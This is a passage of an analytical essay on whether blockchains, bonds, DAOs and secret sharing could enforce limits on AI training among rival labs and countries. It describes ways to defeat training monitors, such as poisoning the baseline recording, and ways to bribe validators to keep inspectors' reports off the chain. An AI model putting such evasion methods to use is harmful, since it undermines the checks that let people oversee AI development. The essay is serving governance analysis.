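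It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and act only when hundreds of chips set off alarms at the same time, as they would in a large training run.

A more serious weakness is that the software learns from a recording of permitted work, and the operator supplies that work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software learns to treat training as normal and can miss hidden training later. Publishing the recording's hash on a blockchain would only make later changes to the bad recording detectable. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording or rerun the jobs that the operator said it contained.

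Kimpson's monitor treats all training as forbidden, which is probably the easiest rule to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in such a rule, under which monitored chips could only run permitted models. She notes that the plan *AI 2040* recommends starting with this rule and adding verified training later. She warns against putting most of the field's effort into it, because checking that training stays within a limit is harder but would allow some training to continue. A ban on all training would stop a hospital from training a small model to read X-rays. The longer a pause lasted, the more such exceptions people would want, and each would need the harder checks.

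## Could promises and rules be put into code?

Detecting forbidden training runs deters a laboratory only if it stands to lose something when caught. The White House pledge of September 2026 carries no penalty. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) reports that in the same month Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked governments to make every other leading company do the same. A company that restrains itself alone may fall behind. Rivals could use a smart contract to make a promise that costs money to break and that binds nobody until all of them have made it.

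### Bonds between rivals

Suppose Acorn and Birch both train leading models. Each prefers both respecting a limit to both racing, but each would do best by racing while the other complies. The table gives invented payoffs in billions of dollars relative to both complying, with Acorn's first.

| | Birch complies | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| Acorn complies | 0, 0 | −130, +80 |
| Acorn defects | +80, −130 | −50, −50 |

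Whatever Birch does, Acorn is $80 billion better off if it defects. It gains $80 billion instead of nothing if Birch cooperates, and loses $50 billion instead of $130 billion if Birch defects. Birch is in the same position, so both defect and each loses $50 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each company now deposits a bond *B*, which it forfeits if someone proves that it trained above the limit. If a company that defects has a probability *p* of losing its bond, defecting gains it *G* but costs it *pB* on average. A company that cares only about its average payoff will comply if *pB* > *G*, so the bond must be larger than *G*/*p*.

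The $80 billion is a rough guess based on what companies have already spent. At $40,000 each, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would have cost $800 billion. Newer chips give more computing for the money, but buildings and power supplies add to the cost. A company that owns a tenth of the chips has spent about $80 billion and presumably expects to earn at least that much back. If it can do so only by staying ahead, it would gain roughly $80 billion by cheating.

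| Chance of losing the bond after cheating | Smallest bond that deters |
|---|---|
| 90% | $89 billion |
| 50% | $160 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion |

Even with excellent monitoring, each company would have to lock up more than it had spent on chips, and with poor monitoring, its bond would have to equal the cost of every AI chip in the world. Bonds therefore can't make up for weak inspection. If a company believes the winner of the race will control superintelligence, *G* has no obvious upper limit, and money may not matter much to the winner.

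False alarms raise the required bond further. If an honest company has a chance *q* of losing its bond by mistake, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*B* > *G*. With a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat and a 5 per cent chance of convicting an innocent company, the bond rises from $160 billion to $178 billion. Each honest company then expects to lose about $9 billion, which in this example is still better than losing $50 billion in a race.

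A company short of cash might deposit some of its own shares, to be forfeited if it is caught cheating. Suppose cheating would double the company's value and the chance of detection is *p*. If the company deposits a fraction *f* of its shares, the owners keep on average 1 − *pf* of a company worth twice as much, so they gain from cheating unless *pf* is at least a half. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, even depositing every share would only reduce their expected gain to zero. A smart contract also can't seize ordinary shares by itself, because their ownership depends on company registers and courts.

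A bond held in digital money can lose value quickly. Ether was worth 16 per cent less on 5 December 2026 than a day earlier, according to EconoTimes, so a bond that was just large enough on the Friday would have been too small on the Saturday. Tokens backed by dollars hold their value better, but their issuer can usually freeze them. Two bonds of $160 billion would also be worth over ten times what attackers would forfeit by finalising conflicting histories on Ethereum. Theft from the contract is a separate risk.

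Gold would instead reduce the gain from cheating. He wants a law requiring open weights for any model that a company offers to the public. Rivals could then copy a better model on the day it came out, so companies would have less reason to rush. But the law would exempt models that companies use only internally, and those might bring the largest gains.

### Nobody is bound until everybody joins

Acorn won't want to deposit $160 billion and stop racing while Birch carries on. An assurance contract solves this by taking effect only when enough others have joined. The code might run as follows:

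1. The contract lists the companies that must join, the limit, the size of the bond and a deadline.
2. Each company deposits its bond.
3. If any listed company has not paid by the deadline, the contract returns every deposit and nobody is bound.
4. If all have paid, the limit takes effect and the contract holds the money for, say, two years.

Acorn risks little by joining, since it gets its money back if Birch stays out. If Birch joins, both move from −50 to 0. An assurance contract like this suits Scott Alexander's second choice, a pause among the careful companies. In the reply that Pace quoted, Alexander accepted that those companies might fail to agree. The contract would remove one cause of failure, the fear of being first.

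The payoffs above assume that Acorn loses 50 in a race, but a leader that expects to gain 20 from one has no reason to sign the deal. The more companies the deal lists, the more of them can block it by staying away, but any rival left off the list can keep racing. A government's secret project would probably not be on any list. Competitors that agree to limit what they make may also break antitrust law unless governments approve.

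### Who reports the violation?

The contract has no direct information about a data centre (the oracle problem again), so it has to act on a report. It might accept signatures from two of three named inspectors, or the kind of proof that a small judge could check. It might also use the forfeited bond to reward whistleblowers. Paying the money to the other companies would be risky, because Birch would then profit from getting Acorn convicted.

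Whoever reports violations would hold great power. A guilty company with $160 billion at stake would gain by paying inspectors anything less than that to stay silent. Raising the bond to deter the company therefore also raises the largest bribe worth paying. The contract could instead keep the money unless inspectors confirm each month that a company has complied. Paying inspectors to stay silent would then not help a guilty company, but an inspector could extort money from an innocent one by refusing to confirm its compliance. Requiring several inspectors from different countries helps against both bribery and extortion.

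An ordinary bank or court could also hold the bonds, and two American companies would probably prefer that. A smart contract makes more sense when one company is American, the other is Chinese, and neither side trusts the other's courts. Even then, the contract would only transfer the money, so a company could forfeit its bond and keep the model.

### Rules made by vote

Some people would also make the rules on a blockchain, through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that uses smart contracts to manage its votes and funds. The most detailed plan for AI is *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024). It covers agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, rather than the chips or training runs that a treaty would limit.

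The plan, called ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), would enter every agent in a global register and assign it to one of four risk tiers. Agents for war or mass surveillance would be illegal. Those that diagnose patients or advise judges would face audits and constant monitoring. Customer service agents would face lighter requirements, and the makers of personal assistants would certify their own products.

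Suppose a hospital's diagnostic agent starts missing illnesses in one group of patients. Data feeds report its results to the blockchain. Validators check the data, and they lose tokens they have deposited if they report falsely. A smart contract compares the results with a standard and withdraws the agent's certificate, a digital token that its owner cannot sell. The hospital can appeal to jurors recruited online. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) of governments, developers, auditors, ethicists, civil society groups and users sets the standard by voting. Experts would have more votes on their own subjects, and members could earn influence through a record of reliable work.

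ETHOS is still only a proposal. Chaffer and colleagues present a conceptual analysis and leave open whether automatic enforcement would reduce delays. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) counts ETHOS among the first governance proposals designed for autonomous agents, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adapts its ideas for use inside companies. How to stop an agent whose owner never registers it remains unresolved. A contract can withdraw an agent's certificate, but the agent will keep running unless whoever supplies its computers requires one.

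Ethereum's agent registries have got much further, though their aim is smaller. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard to help agents from different organisations find and hire one another. An identity registry lists the agents, a reputation registry collects reviews, and a validation registry records independent checks of their work, such as rerunning a job. The standard leaves penalties for dishonest checkers to other projects. The identity and reputation registries have been live since January 2026, although *AgentValve* (2026) still called ERC-8004 a proposed standard in October.

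In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service others could contact. Most of the rest were placeholders.

The reviews were worse. On Ethereum, 73.5 per cent of reviewers showed signs of being Sybils, accounts that one person runs while posing as many. On Base the figure was 90.6 per cent, and removing the suspected Sybils' reviews would have left 86.8 per cent of rated agents there with none. A fake review cost about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other chains. More than 98 per cent of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

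The validation registry, the part of the system that most resembles inspection, might have supplied better evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on any of the three main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) likewise covers only identities and reviews. A regulator could require real names and reject anonymous reviews, but it would then be relying on its own identity checks.

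### How DAOs have voted

Most DAOs give one vote per token, so whoever buys more tokens gets more votes. In 2022 the analytics firm Chainalysis found that in ten large DAOs, fewer than 1 per cent of holders had 90 per cent of the voting power.

Voting code can work as written and still let an attacker take a project's funds, as happened to Beanstalk in April 2022. Beanstalk issued a digital currency that was meant to stay at one dollar, and gave votes to people who deposited money with it. Its emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after only a day. An attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds to themselves, waited a day, and borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no security because the borrower repays them within the same transaction. In that one transaction, the attacker also deposited the borrowed money, got more than two thirds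 of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

In July 2024, a group known as the Golden Boys needed no trick to win a vote at Compound, a lending project. It proposed to move 499,000 of the project's tokens, then worth about $24 million, into a fund it had designed. Two earlier attempts had failed, but the third passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Compound had 10 million tokens, so about 13 per cent of them voted, and fewer than 7 per cent were enough to win. A few days later, the group negotiated a deal in which it gave up the money in return for a plan to pay income to token holders.

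At that price, the winning votes were worth about $33 million. A company with $80 billion in chips could easily afford that many. These are financial projects with few rules about who may vote, and an AI regime could be stricter. But much more would depend on its votes, so people would also try harder to gain control of them.

Buterin's *Moving beyond coin voting governance* (2021) criticised this kind of voting eight months before the Beanstalk attack. According to ForkLog, his two main objections were that token holders are unequal and have different interests, and that attackers can buy votes in various ways. Small holders have little reason to study a proposal that their votes will hardly affect, while large holders may have other investments that the decision would help. Someone who borrows tokens can vote with them without caring what happens to their value. Buterin still held this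 view in January 2026, when he called voting by token holders inefficient and open to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

One of his remedies is to limit what a vote can do. Beanstalk would probably have survived if it had counted only votes held for at least a month. For an AI regime, the code might let members lower the training cap freely but raise it by no more than a tenth a year, and only after a month's delay. The delay should apply only to loosening the rules, because a new discovery could make the cap dangerously high overnight.

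Another remedy is secret voting. Zero-knowledge proofs could let everyone check the count while preventing voters from proving how they voted, so a buyer couldn't tell whether a bribe had worked. Buterin also suggested using AI to help voters who have too many decisions to make, but that would fit poorly with a body whose job is to restrain AI.

### Who counts as a voter?

Giving each person one vote would stop the rich from buying influence so directly, but a blockchain identifies only accounts, so someone has to confirm that each account belongs to a different person. Governments could check passports, though a government could then invent voters or exclude its exiles. A company could scan people's eyes, as World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already does. This makes the company a gatekeeper, and poor people may sell their credentials. Giving each registered agent a vote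 would be worse, because the top 1 per cent of wallets on Ethereum own 58.5 per cent of the agents there.

Juries reduce the work, since a few randomly chosen people can study a case properly, but they depend just as much on each member being a different person. A group that controls 20 per cent of the places in the pool has a majority on about 3 per cent of seven-person juries, rising to 29 per cent if it controls 40 per cent of the places. If fake members made up the same share of the pool as suspected Sybils did among Ethereum's reviewers, and one group controlled them all, it would have a majority on about 91 per cent of juries. An attacker who can bring cases repeatedly needs only one favourable draw, unless the decision can be appealed.

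Members could also delegate their votes to experts, or give experts extra votes as ETHOS would. Either way, somebody must decide who is an expert. Many of the people who know most about training large models work for the laboratories that the rules would restrict. Scores for past participation don't remove the need for somebody to decide, because existing participants would judge the newcomers.

A treaty organisation avoids most of these difficulties because its members' identities are known. Thirty states can each hold a key and cast a vote, and nobody can gain extra votes by creating false identities (a Sybil attack). The DAO is then an ordinary council with an electronic ballot, except that the code carries out each decision at once, so a secretariat cannot ignore it. The Beanstalk vote suggests adding a delay before decisions take effect, so that somebody can intervene.

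### Dividing a model between countries

With bonds and votes, each laboratory keeps its model. In the final part of his November 2026 essay, Buterin considers how he would approach AI safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to open weights. EconoTimes reported that his idea, which he calls a "transparent sandbox", would physically split the weights among several countries, which could be done in more than one way.

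The simple way to share control of a model among countries is to split it into pieces. A language model passes its data through a series of layers, so Washington could hold the first third, Geneva the second and Singapore the last. For each token, the data would have to travel a loop of about 32,600 kilometres through all three cities. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so one conversation could proceed at no more than about six tokens a second. That is slow but usable, and the chips could stay busy by serving many conversations at once. Splitting the model gives only modest protection, however, because two countries that combined their pieces could probably train replacements for the missing layers at far less than the original cost.

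Secret sharing gives better protection. Buterin (2014), in *Secret Sharing DAOs*, explained it with straight lines. Suppose one of the weights is 5. A random slope, such as 3, gives the line *y* = 3*x* + 5. The first country receives the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 8, the second its height at *x* = 2, which is 11, and the third its height at *x* = 3, which is 14. Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at *x* = 0 is the weight, 5. One country alone learns nothing, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. (Real systems use a kind of clock arithmetic, because with ordinary numbers a share could give a hint.) A scheme that requires three countries uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

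The countries can also calculate with the shares without putting the weights together. For example, a second number, 2, on the line *y* = 4*x* + 2 has shares 6, 10 and 14. If each country adds its own two shares, the results are 14, 21 and 28. These lie on the line *y* = 7*x* + 7, which equals 7 at *x* = 0, the sum of the two original numbers.

Multiplication is harder. Multiplying the two lines gives *y* = 12*x*² + 26*x* + 10, which still equals the right answer, 10, at *x* = 0. But this is a parabola, so two countries are no longer enough to recover the result, and another multiplication would mean even more were needed. The countries have to exchange messages to turn the parabola back into a line. As Buterin pointed out, waiting for these messages limits the speed more than the computing does.

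Countries can do many multiplications in one exchange, but each layer of the model has to wait for the one before it. A model with 100 layers and 20 exchanges per layer would take 200 seconds to produce one token if each exchange between continents took a tenth of a second. PUMA, a 2023 paper on a system of this kind, reported about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Newer methods are faster, but better chips can't remove the delay caused by distance. A laboratory might accept such delays for a few questions about a very dangerous model, but it could not run a commercial service with them.

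An arrangement that needs less computation would keep the encrypted weights in one building and split only the key among countries. The key is a short number, so splitting it takes almost no computation, and the model runs at full speed once enough countries have released their shares. But while it runs, the complete weights are inside that building's chips. Whoever controls the building may be able to extract them, much as a data centre's owner may be able to defeat attestation.

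The number of shares required raises the same trade-off as the weekly signatures. If all three countries must take part, any one of them can switch the model off, or destroy it by deleting its share. If two are enough, two can secretly rebuild the model, and their copy of the weights would never expire as a weekly permission does. Buterin's 2014 design would regularly pass fresh shares to new holders, chosen at random from people who had paid a deposit. That might suit a currency, but few governments would entrust a dangerous model to strangers. The new shares also would not cancel the old ones, so former holders who had kept enough of their shares could still combine them.

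If a model is divided only after training, the laboratory that trained it has had all the weights, and no one can prove that it deleted every copy. To avoid this, the countries would have to divide the training as well, which takes far more computation than answering questions and would be delayed in the same way at every step. Even then, anyone who could ask the finished model enough questions could train another model on its answers.

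## Is the chain itself beyond state and corporate control?

The bonds, votes and published signatures considered so far all depend on a chain that nobody can stop or overrule. Ethereum has run since 2015 under pressure from governments, thieves and its own developers, so its record is a fair test of whether such a chain exists. But that record is about money, and a government that thought its survival depended on AI would probably apply more pressure than any has so far.

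### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pools many people's money so that outsiders cannot tell who paid whom. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. Nobody could switch it off, because its developers had already given up the power to change the contracts.

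The pressure fell instead on people and companies connected to the contracts. GitHub took down the code. Infura and Alchemy, two companies that connect wallets to Ethereum, stopped passing on requests to the contracts. Dutch police arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, within days, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges.

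Many of the people who make Ethereum's blocks also began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Most validators accept ready-made blocks, along with a payment, from specialists called builders, who send them through intermediaries called relays. The *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) explains that a relay shows the validator only a header and hands over the contents once the validator has signed. The validator therefore cannot see what the builder left out, and a few relays can filter most of the chain.

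*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that relays promising to follow the sanctions at first supplied more than 80 per cent of the blocks sold through relays. The share of all blocks that came from filtering relays peaked at 79 per cent in November 2022, though most of those blocks would have contained no Tornado Cash transaction anyway. By February 2023 the share had fallen below half, as validators moved to relays that did not filter. Builders then began to filter transactions, and about a year later those that filtered were making roughly 70 per cent of the blocks sold through relays. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and in March 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Some filtering had gone on for more than two years before the court's ruling led to the removal of the reason for it.

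### Delay and exclusion

Tornado Cash transactions still got through. The survey *SoK* (2022) found that only one of the four relays that claimed to comply had let no sanctioned transactions through by early November 2022, and none adapted promptly when the Treasury updated its list that month. Since other relays did not filter at all, the survey concluded that the sanctions delayed these transactions but did not keep them off the chain.

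If a share *c* of blocks leaves out a transaction, and the producer of each block is chosen at random, the transaction waits for 1/(1 − *c*) blocks on average, at 12 seconds each.

| Share of blocks that leave it out | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds |
| 79% | 57 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 99.99% | 33 hours |

A weekly signature for AI chips could withstand any of these. A week has 50,400 blocks, and even if each had a 99.99 per cent chance of leaving out the message, the chance that all of them would do so is less than 1 per cent. A short deadline is riskier. If Birch had one hour to contest the loss of its bond, and each block had a 99 per cent chance of leaving out its appeal, Birch would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing the deadline.

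To exclude a transaction altogether, validators would have to reject other people's blocks that contain it. If they held more than half the stake, they could outvote everyone else on which blocks to build on, and with two thirds they could make the censored version final. No government has forced Ethereum's validators to do this. Some other public chains would be easier to filter. On BNB Smart Chain, only approved builders may submit blocks, so someone has filtered the contents before a validator sees them, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026).

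Tornado Cash suffered much more than a minute's delay. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked its deposits, withdrawals and new users on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. It found that activity collapsed after the sanctions, with the pools for large sums emptying first, and did not recover after the Treasury lifted them. The contracts kept working throughout. A government that opposed a chip register could likewise leave the chain alone and prosecute any dealer who used the register.

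Ethereum's developers designed a defence against filtering called FOCIL. For each block, a committee of 16 randomly chosen validators would list transactions they had seen waiting, and other validators would reject a block whose builder ignored the lists. If 79 per cent of validators filtered, the chance that all 16 would leave out a given transaction would be about 2 per cent. FOCIL would stop a few powerful builders from filtering transactions, but it would not work against a majority of validators who agreed to ignore the lists.

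In January 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that funds much of the work on the protocol, reported that developers had moved FOCIL out of the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, to keep it small. FOCIL then became a centrepiece of the following upgrade, Hegotá. According to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), developers agreed on 3 December 2026 to drop it from Hegotá too, and its own champions led the withdrawal. They wanted to use the time to replace Ethereum's cryptography. The decision still has to be ratified on a further call, but more than four years after the sanctions, Ethereum has no rule that forces a block to include an unpopular transaction.

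### The time Ethereum overruled a contract

In 2016 a fund called The DAO raised about $150 million in ether, roughly 14 per cent of all ether at the time. Its contract paid out withdrawals before reducing the investor's balance. In June an attacker used this flaw to take 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million, though a built-in waiting period kept the attacker from spending it for several weeks.

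Some people argued that the loss should stand because the contract had run exactly as written, but most of the community disagreed. In July the developers released software that moved the money to a new contract, from which investors could collect refunds. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent of the vote favoured the change, though the voters held only about one twentieth of all ether. Most of those running Ethereum installed the new software. A minority refused and continued the old chain, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

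This is an awkward precedent for a neutral mechanism. Buterin supported the change, which singled out particular accounts and so breaks the first of his four rules. Many of the people who decided on it also had money in the fund. If a contract took Acorn's $160 billion bond, Acorn's shareholders and lenders would have a strong incentive to campaign for a similar rescue, whether or not Acorn was guilty.

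The community has since become much less willing to intervene. In 2017 a fault in a widely used wallet permanently froze about 514,000 ether, and proposals to release it failed. Developers also rejected calls to reverse a far larger theft in 2025. Intervention is therefore unlikely in ordinary cases, but it remains possible whenever enough people want it, as they might in a dispute over who may build superintelligence.

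A split would also leave two copies of any chip register, both covering the same physical chips and sharing the same valid history up to the fork. Inspectors and courts would have to choose which copy to believe, so the governments behind them would decide the matter rather than the network.

### Who runs Ethereum

A few organisations run a large share of Ethereum's validators. Jiang, Yeo and Wen (2026), in *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship*, list the largest holders of staked ether:

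| Operator | Share of stake | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lido | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Binance | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| ether.fi | 5.2% | 35.8% |
| Coinbase | 4.5% | 40.3% |
| Kraken | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| Figment | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Blockdaemon | 2.7% | 50.5% |

Three names in the table are enough to stop blocks from becoming final, and seven are enough to outvote everyone else. The table somewhat overstates the danger, because Lido is a pool that spreads its customers' ether among dozens of operators. But some of those operators, such as Figment, also appear in the table under their own names. Coinbase and Kraken are American companies that would find it hard to defy an American court.

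Concentration may discourage one kind of attack. In earlier work that Jiang and colleagues build on, validators profit by colluding to shut out others and share the excluded validators' rewards, and each does best by joining. But a large validator loses a great deal if the group forms without it. In simulations with Ethereum's actual stakes, Jiang and colleagues found that large validators would on average earn less from the attack than from behaving honestly if the group needed more than about 5,800 of 10,040 validators to escape notice, counting each large operator as one validator. This assumes that validators join in random order and care only about rewards, but a company under a court order has other concerns.

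Software is another bottleneck. If validators with more than two thirds of the stake ran the same program, a mistake in it could make a false history final. In early 2024 most estimates put one program, Geth, above that level, though its share has since fallen. A similar failure occurred in February 2025 on Holesky, an Ethereum test network with no real money at stake. Three programs had the same wrong setting, so most validators followed an invalid chain, and the network took two weeks to recover.

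Many validators also rent computers from hosting companies. In November 2022 the German company Hetzner blocked validators for Solana, another public chain, for violating the company's terms of service. About a fifth of Solana's stake went offline at once, although the chain kept running. Amazon's cloud is another popular host, and an outage there in October 2025 disrupted Infura. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, so an AI control regime on Ethereum would run partly on machines owned by a company it was meant to control.

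In January 2026 Buterin wrote that Ethereum had slipped backwards over ten years, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Running a node (a computer that checks the chain for itself) had become too difficult, and most wallets relied on companies like Infura and Alchemy to tell them what the chain contained. He proposed a "walkaway test", which Ethereum would pass if it could keep working after all its founders and core developers had left for good. He also worried that Ethereum's dependence on "PhD-level cryptography" would leave a small technical elite in charge. His remedies include better software for ordinary laptops, which would help people detect a false history but would not give them any more votes.

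### What an attack should cost

None of this would matter much if corrupting the chain cost more than an attacker could gain from it. Budish (2025) argues in *Trust at Scale* that this condition puts a severe economic limit on blockchains.

On a chain like Bitcoin, participants called miners compete for payments by doing large amounts of computation. Competition drives the miners' spending up until it roughly equals what the network pays them. If an attacker needs to match all of their computing power for one day, the attack costs about one day's payments. To deter an attack that would bring a one-time gain of $1 billion, the network therefore has to pay miners about $1 billion every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

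The cost of security also rises in proportion to what an attacker could gain. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and Anonymous, Decentralized Trust on the Blockchain*, an earlier version of the argument, puts the cost of guarding against a $1 billion attack at 1,000 times that of guarding against a $1 million one. Law is much cheaper at large scale, because the police and courts that deter small frauds can also deter big ones.

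Ethereum does better than this example because cheats can lose their deposits as well as their running costs. The sums below use the 43.8 million ether staked at the end of September and the closing price of $1,328 on 5 December, from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026).

| Share of stake | Ether | Value | What its holders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 14.6 million | $19.4 billion | Stop blocks from becoming final for a while |
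| Two thirds | 29.2 million | $38.8 billion | Make any version they liked final |

One third of Ethereum's stake is also the minimum that validators would forfeit for finalising conflicting histories. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. One third of Ethereum's stake is worth about 2 per cent of that sum, and two thirds about 4 per cent.

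Those commitments show what one company will pay to stay in the race, not what it could gain by attacking Ethereum, which depends on what the chain controls. Someone who controlled every validator could block the signatures that keep AI chips running, or fake their publication, but could not forge them. Altering a register of chips would not move the chips themselves. Bonds are the most exposed because the money is on the chain. If Acorn had broken its promise and stood to lose $160 billion, it could profitably pay validators tens of billions to keep the inspectors' report off the chain until the contract expired.

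If an attacker would gain *V* and forfeit one third of the stake, the stake must be worth more than 3*V* to deter the attack. If validators expect a return of 3 per cent a year (an assumed figure), the network must pay them at least 9 per cent of *V* every year. For the $80 billion that a company might gain by cheating in the earlier example, the stake would have to be $240 billion, about four times the present one, and the payments to validators $7.2 billion a year. For a gain of $895 billion, the stake would have to be $2.7 trillion and the payments about $80 billion a year.

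The chain's defences also weaken whenever its currency loses value. Ether reached $2,684 in the third quarter, according to *Ether (ETH) Falls to $2,307.35 After a 2.26% Daily Decline* (EconoTimes, 2026). At that price, one third of the stake was worth $39 billion, twice as much as on 5 December. Panic about security caused part of the fall. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies lost $203 billion in 24 hours after official warnings about encryption. Doubts about the chain's security therefore make an attack cheaper by lowering the currency's price.

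### Could anyone really buy that much?

The sums above understate what an attacker would have to pay to buy the stake. Holders of staked ether may not want to sell, and staking new ether also enlarges the total. An outsider would have to add 21.9 million ether to the existing 43.8 million to hold one third of the stake. Holding two thirds would take 87.6 million, but only about 77 million ether are unstaked. Buying even a quarter of those would drive the price up sharply. Ethereum also admits at most about 57,600 ether of new stake a day, so the 21.9 million would take more than a year to pass through a public queue.

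A government with jurisdiction over the main operators could attack the chain without buying any stake. Exchanges and staking companies control the keys for ether that belongs to their customers, so ordering a few of them to take part would cost the government almost nothing. If the network confiscated the stake, the customers would bear the loss. Budish's calculations don't cover this case because they assume that the attacker pays. The chain's protection against such orders is that its operators are spread across several countries, some of them rivals.

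The usual reply to Budish is confiscating a validator's stake, which Ethereum's developers call slashing. This is a good reply when validators sign conflicting histories, because their signatures prove the offence. It is little use against censorship, because a validator that leaves out a transaction signs nothing contradictory and can always say it never received the transaction.

Buterin and others also reply that users can fork. If attackers captured most of the stake, everyone else could agree on a new version of Ethereum that deleted the attackers' deposits. The attackers would then have to buy new stake for each further attempt. The DAO fork shows that a community can do something like this, and the prospect of a fork should make capture less attractive.

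But a fork takes days or weeks of argument, during which nobody knows which chain counts. The companies that issue digital dollars would have an outsized say, because they can honour their tokens on only one of the two chains and most traders would follow the dollars. The small light client inside each AI chip could not weigh the arguments as people can, and might need an update to recognise the new chain. Whoever signed that update would decide which chain the chips followed.

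Law could supply some of the missing deterrence, and Budish's 2024 draft limits his claim to chains without the law's implicit support. Under a treaty, states could promise to prosecute anyone who attacked the register or the bonds, which would probably be much cheaper than a stake of $2.7 trillion. But the chain would then be safe because governments protected it, so it would not be beyond their control.

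### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

The largest theft in the history of cryptocurrency happened without an attack on the chain. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, an exchange that kept it in a wallet requiring several authorised people to approve any transfer. The hackers had tampered with the web page on which those people reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed replaced the wallet's code and gave the hackers control. The signatures were genuine, so Ethereum correctly carried out the transaction.

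The same failure could defeat a threshold signature rule for AI. Three international bodies might each believe they were approving next week's message while signing a change to the list of signers. Requiring more signatures would not have protected Bybit, because every signer saw the same false page. Each body would need its own software from a different supplier to decode what it was about to sign, and preferably a device that could sign only weekly messages.

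A fault in a contract's code can be just as costly, and AI models have become good at finding such faults. In December 2025 Anthropic published a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, working on simulated copies, together broke 207 of them. Some of these attacks were in the models' training data, but the best models still took a simulated $4.6 million from contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025. Two of these models also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults, and each found two new faults, together worth $3,694. One model's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract.

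That was barely profitable, but the models were improving quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit about 72 per cent of the faults in another benchmark, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-5, released six months earlier. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger still. Attackers would spend far more than $1.22 looking for faults in a contract that held $160 billion.

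Defenders have an advantage because they can use the same models before they publish a contract. They can also keep the contract short and prove with a computer that it meets its specification. Such a proof does not help if the specification is wrong, as it was for the voting rules that cost Beanstalk its funds.

A designer also has to decide whether anyone may repair the code later. Faults are permanent if nobody can, as with Tornado Cash, but giving someone that power gives attackers a reason to steal it, as they did at Bybit. A public delay before changes take effect, like the one for votes, would give people time to notice a false instruction, but it would also leave a known fault open until the repair took effect.

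### Cryptography within a chip's lifetime

Most of Ethereum's signatures rely on elliptic curves, which make it easy to calculate a public key from a private one but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to do the reverse on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it. None exists yet, but Google's researchers estimated in March 2026 that one would need about 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits, some 20 times fewer than people had thought.

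The Ethereum Foundation plans to have quantum-resistant cryptography throughout Ethereum by December 2029 (*EF Protocol*, 2026). It assumes that a quantum computer able to break Ethereum's current cryptography could exist by 2030. It calls this assumption deliberately aggressive, since most credible estimates are later. Accounts should be able to switch to new kinds of signature one by one, but validators' signatures can change only through an upgrade of the whole network. The complete change would come in the fifth upgrade after Glamsterdam. As a fallback, the Foundation wants a simpler version that would keep the chain running with weaker guarantees, but as of September 2026 its researchers had not decided how much weaker.

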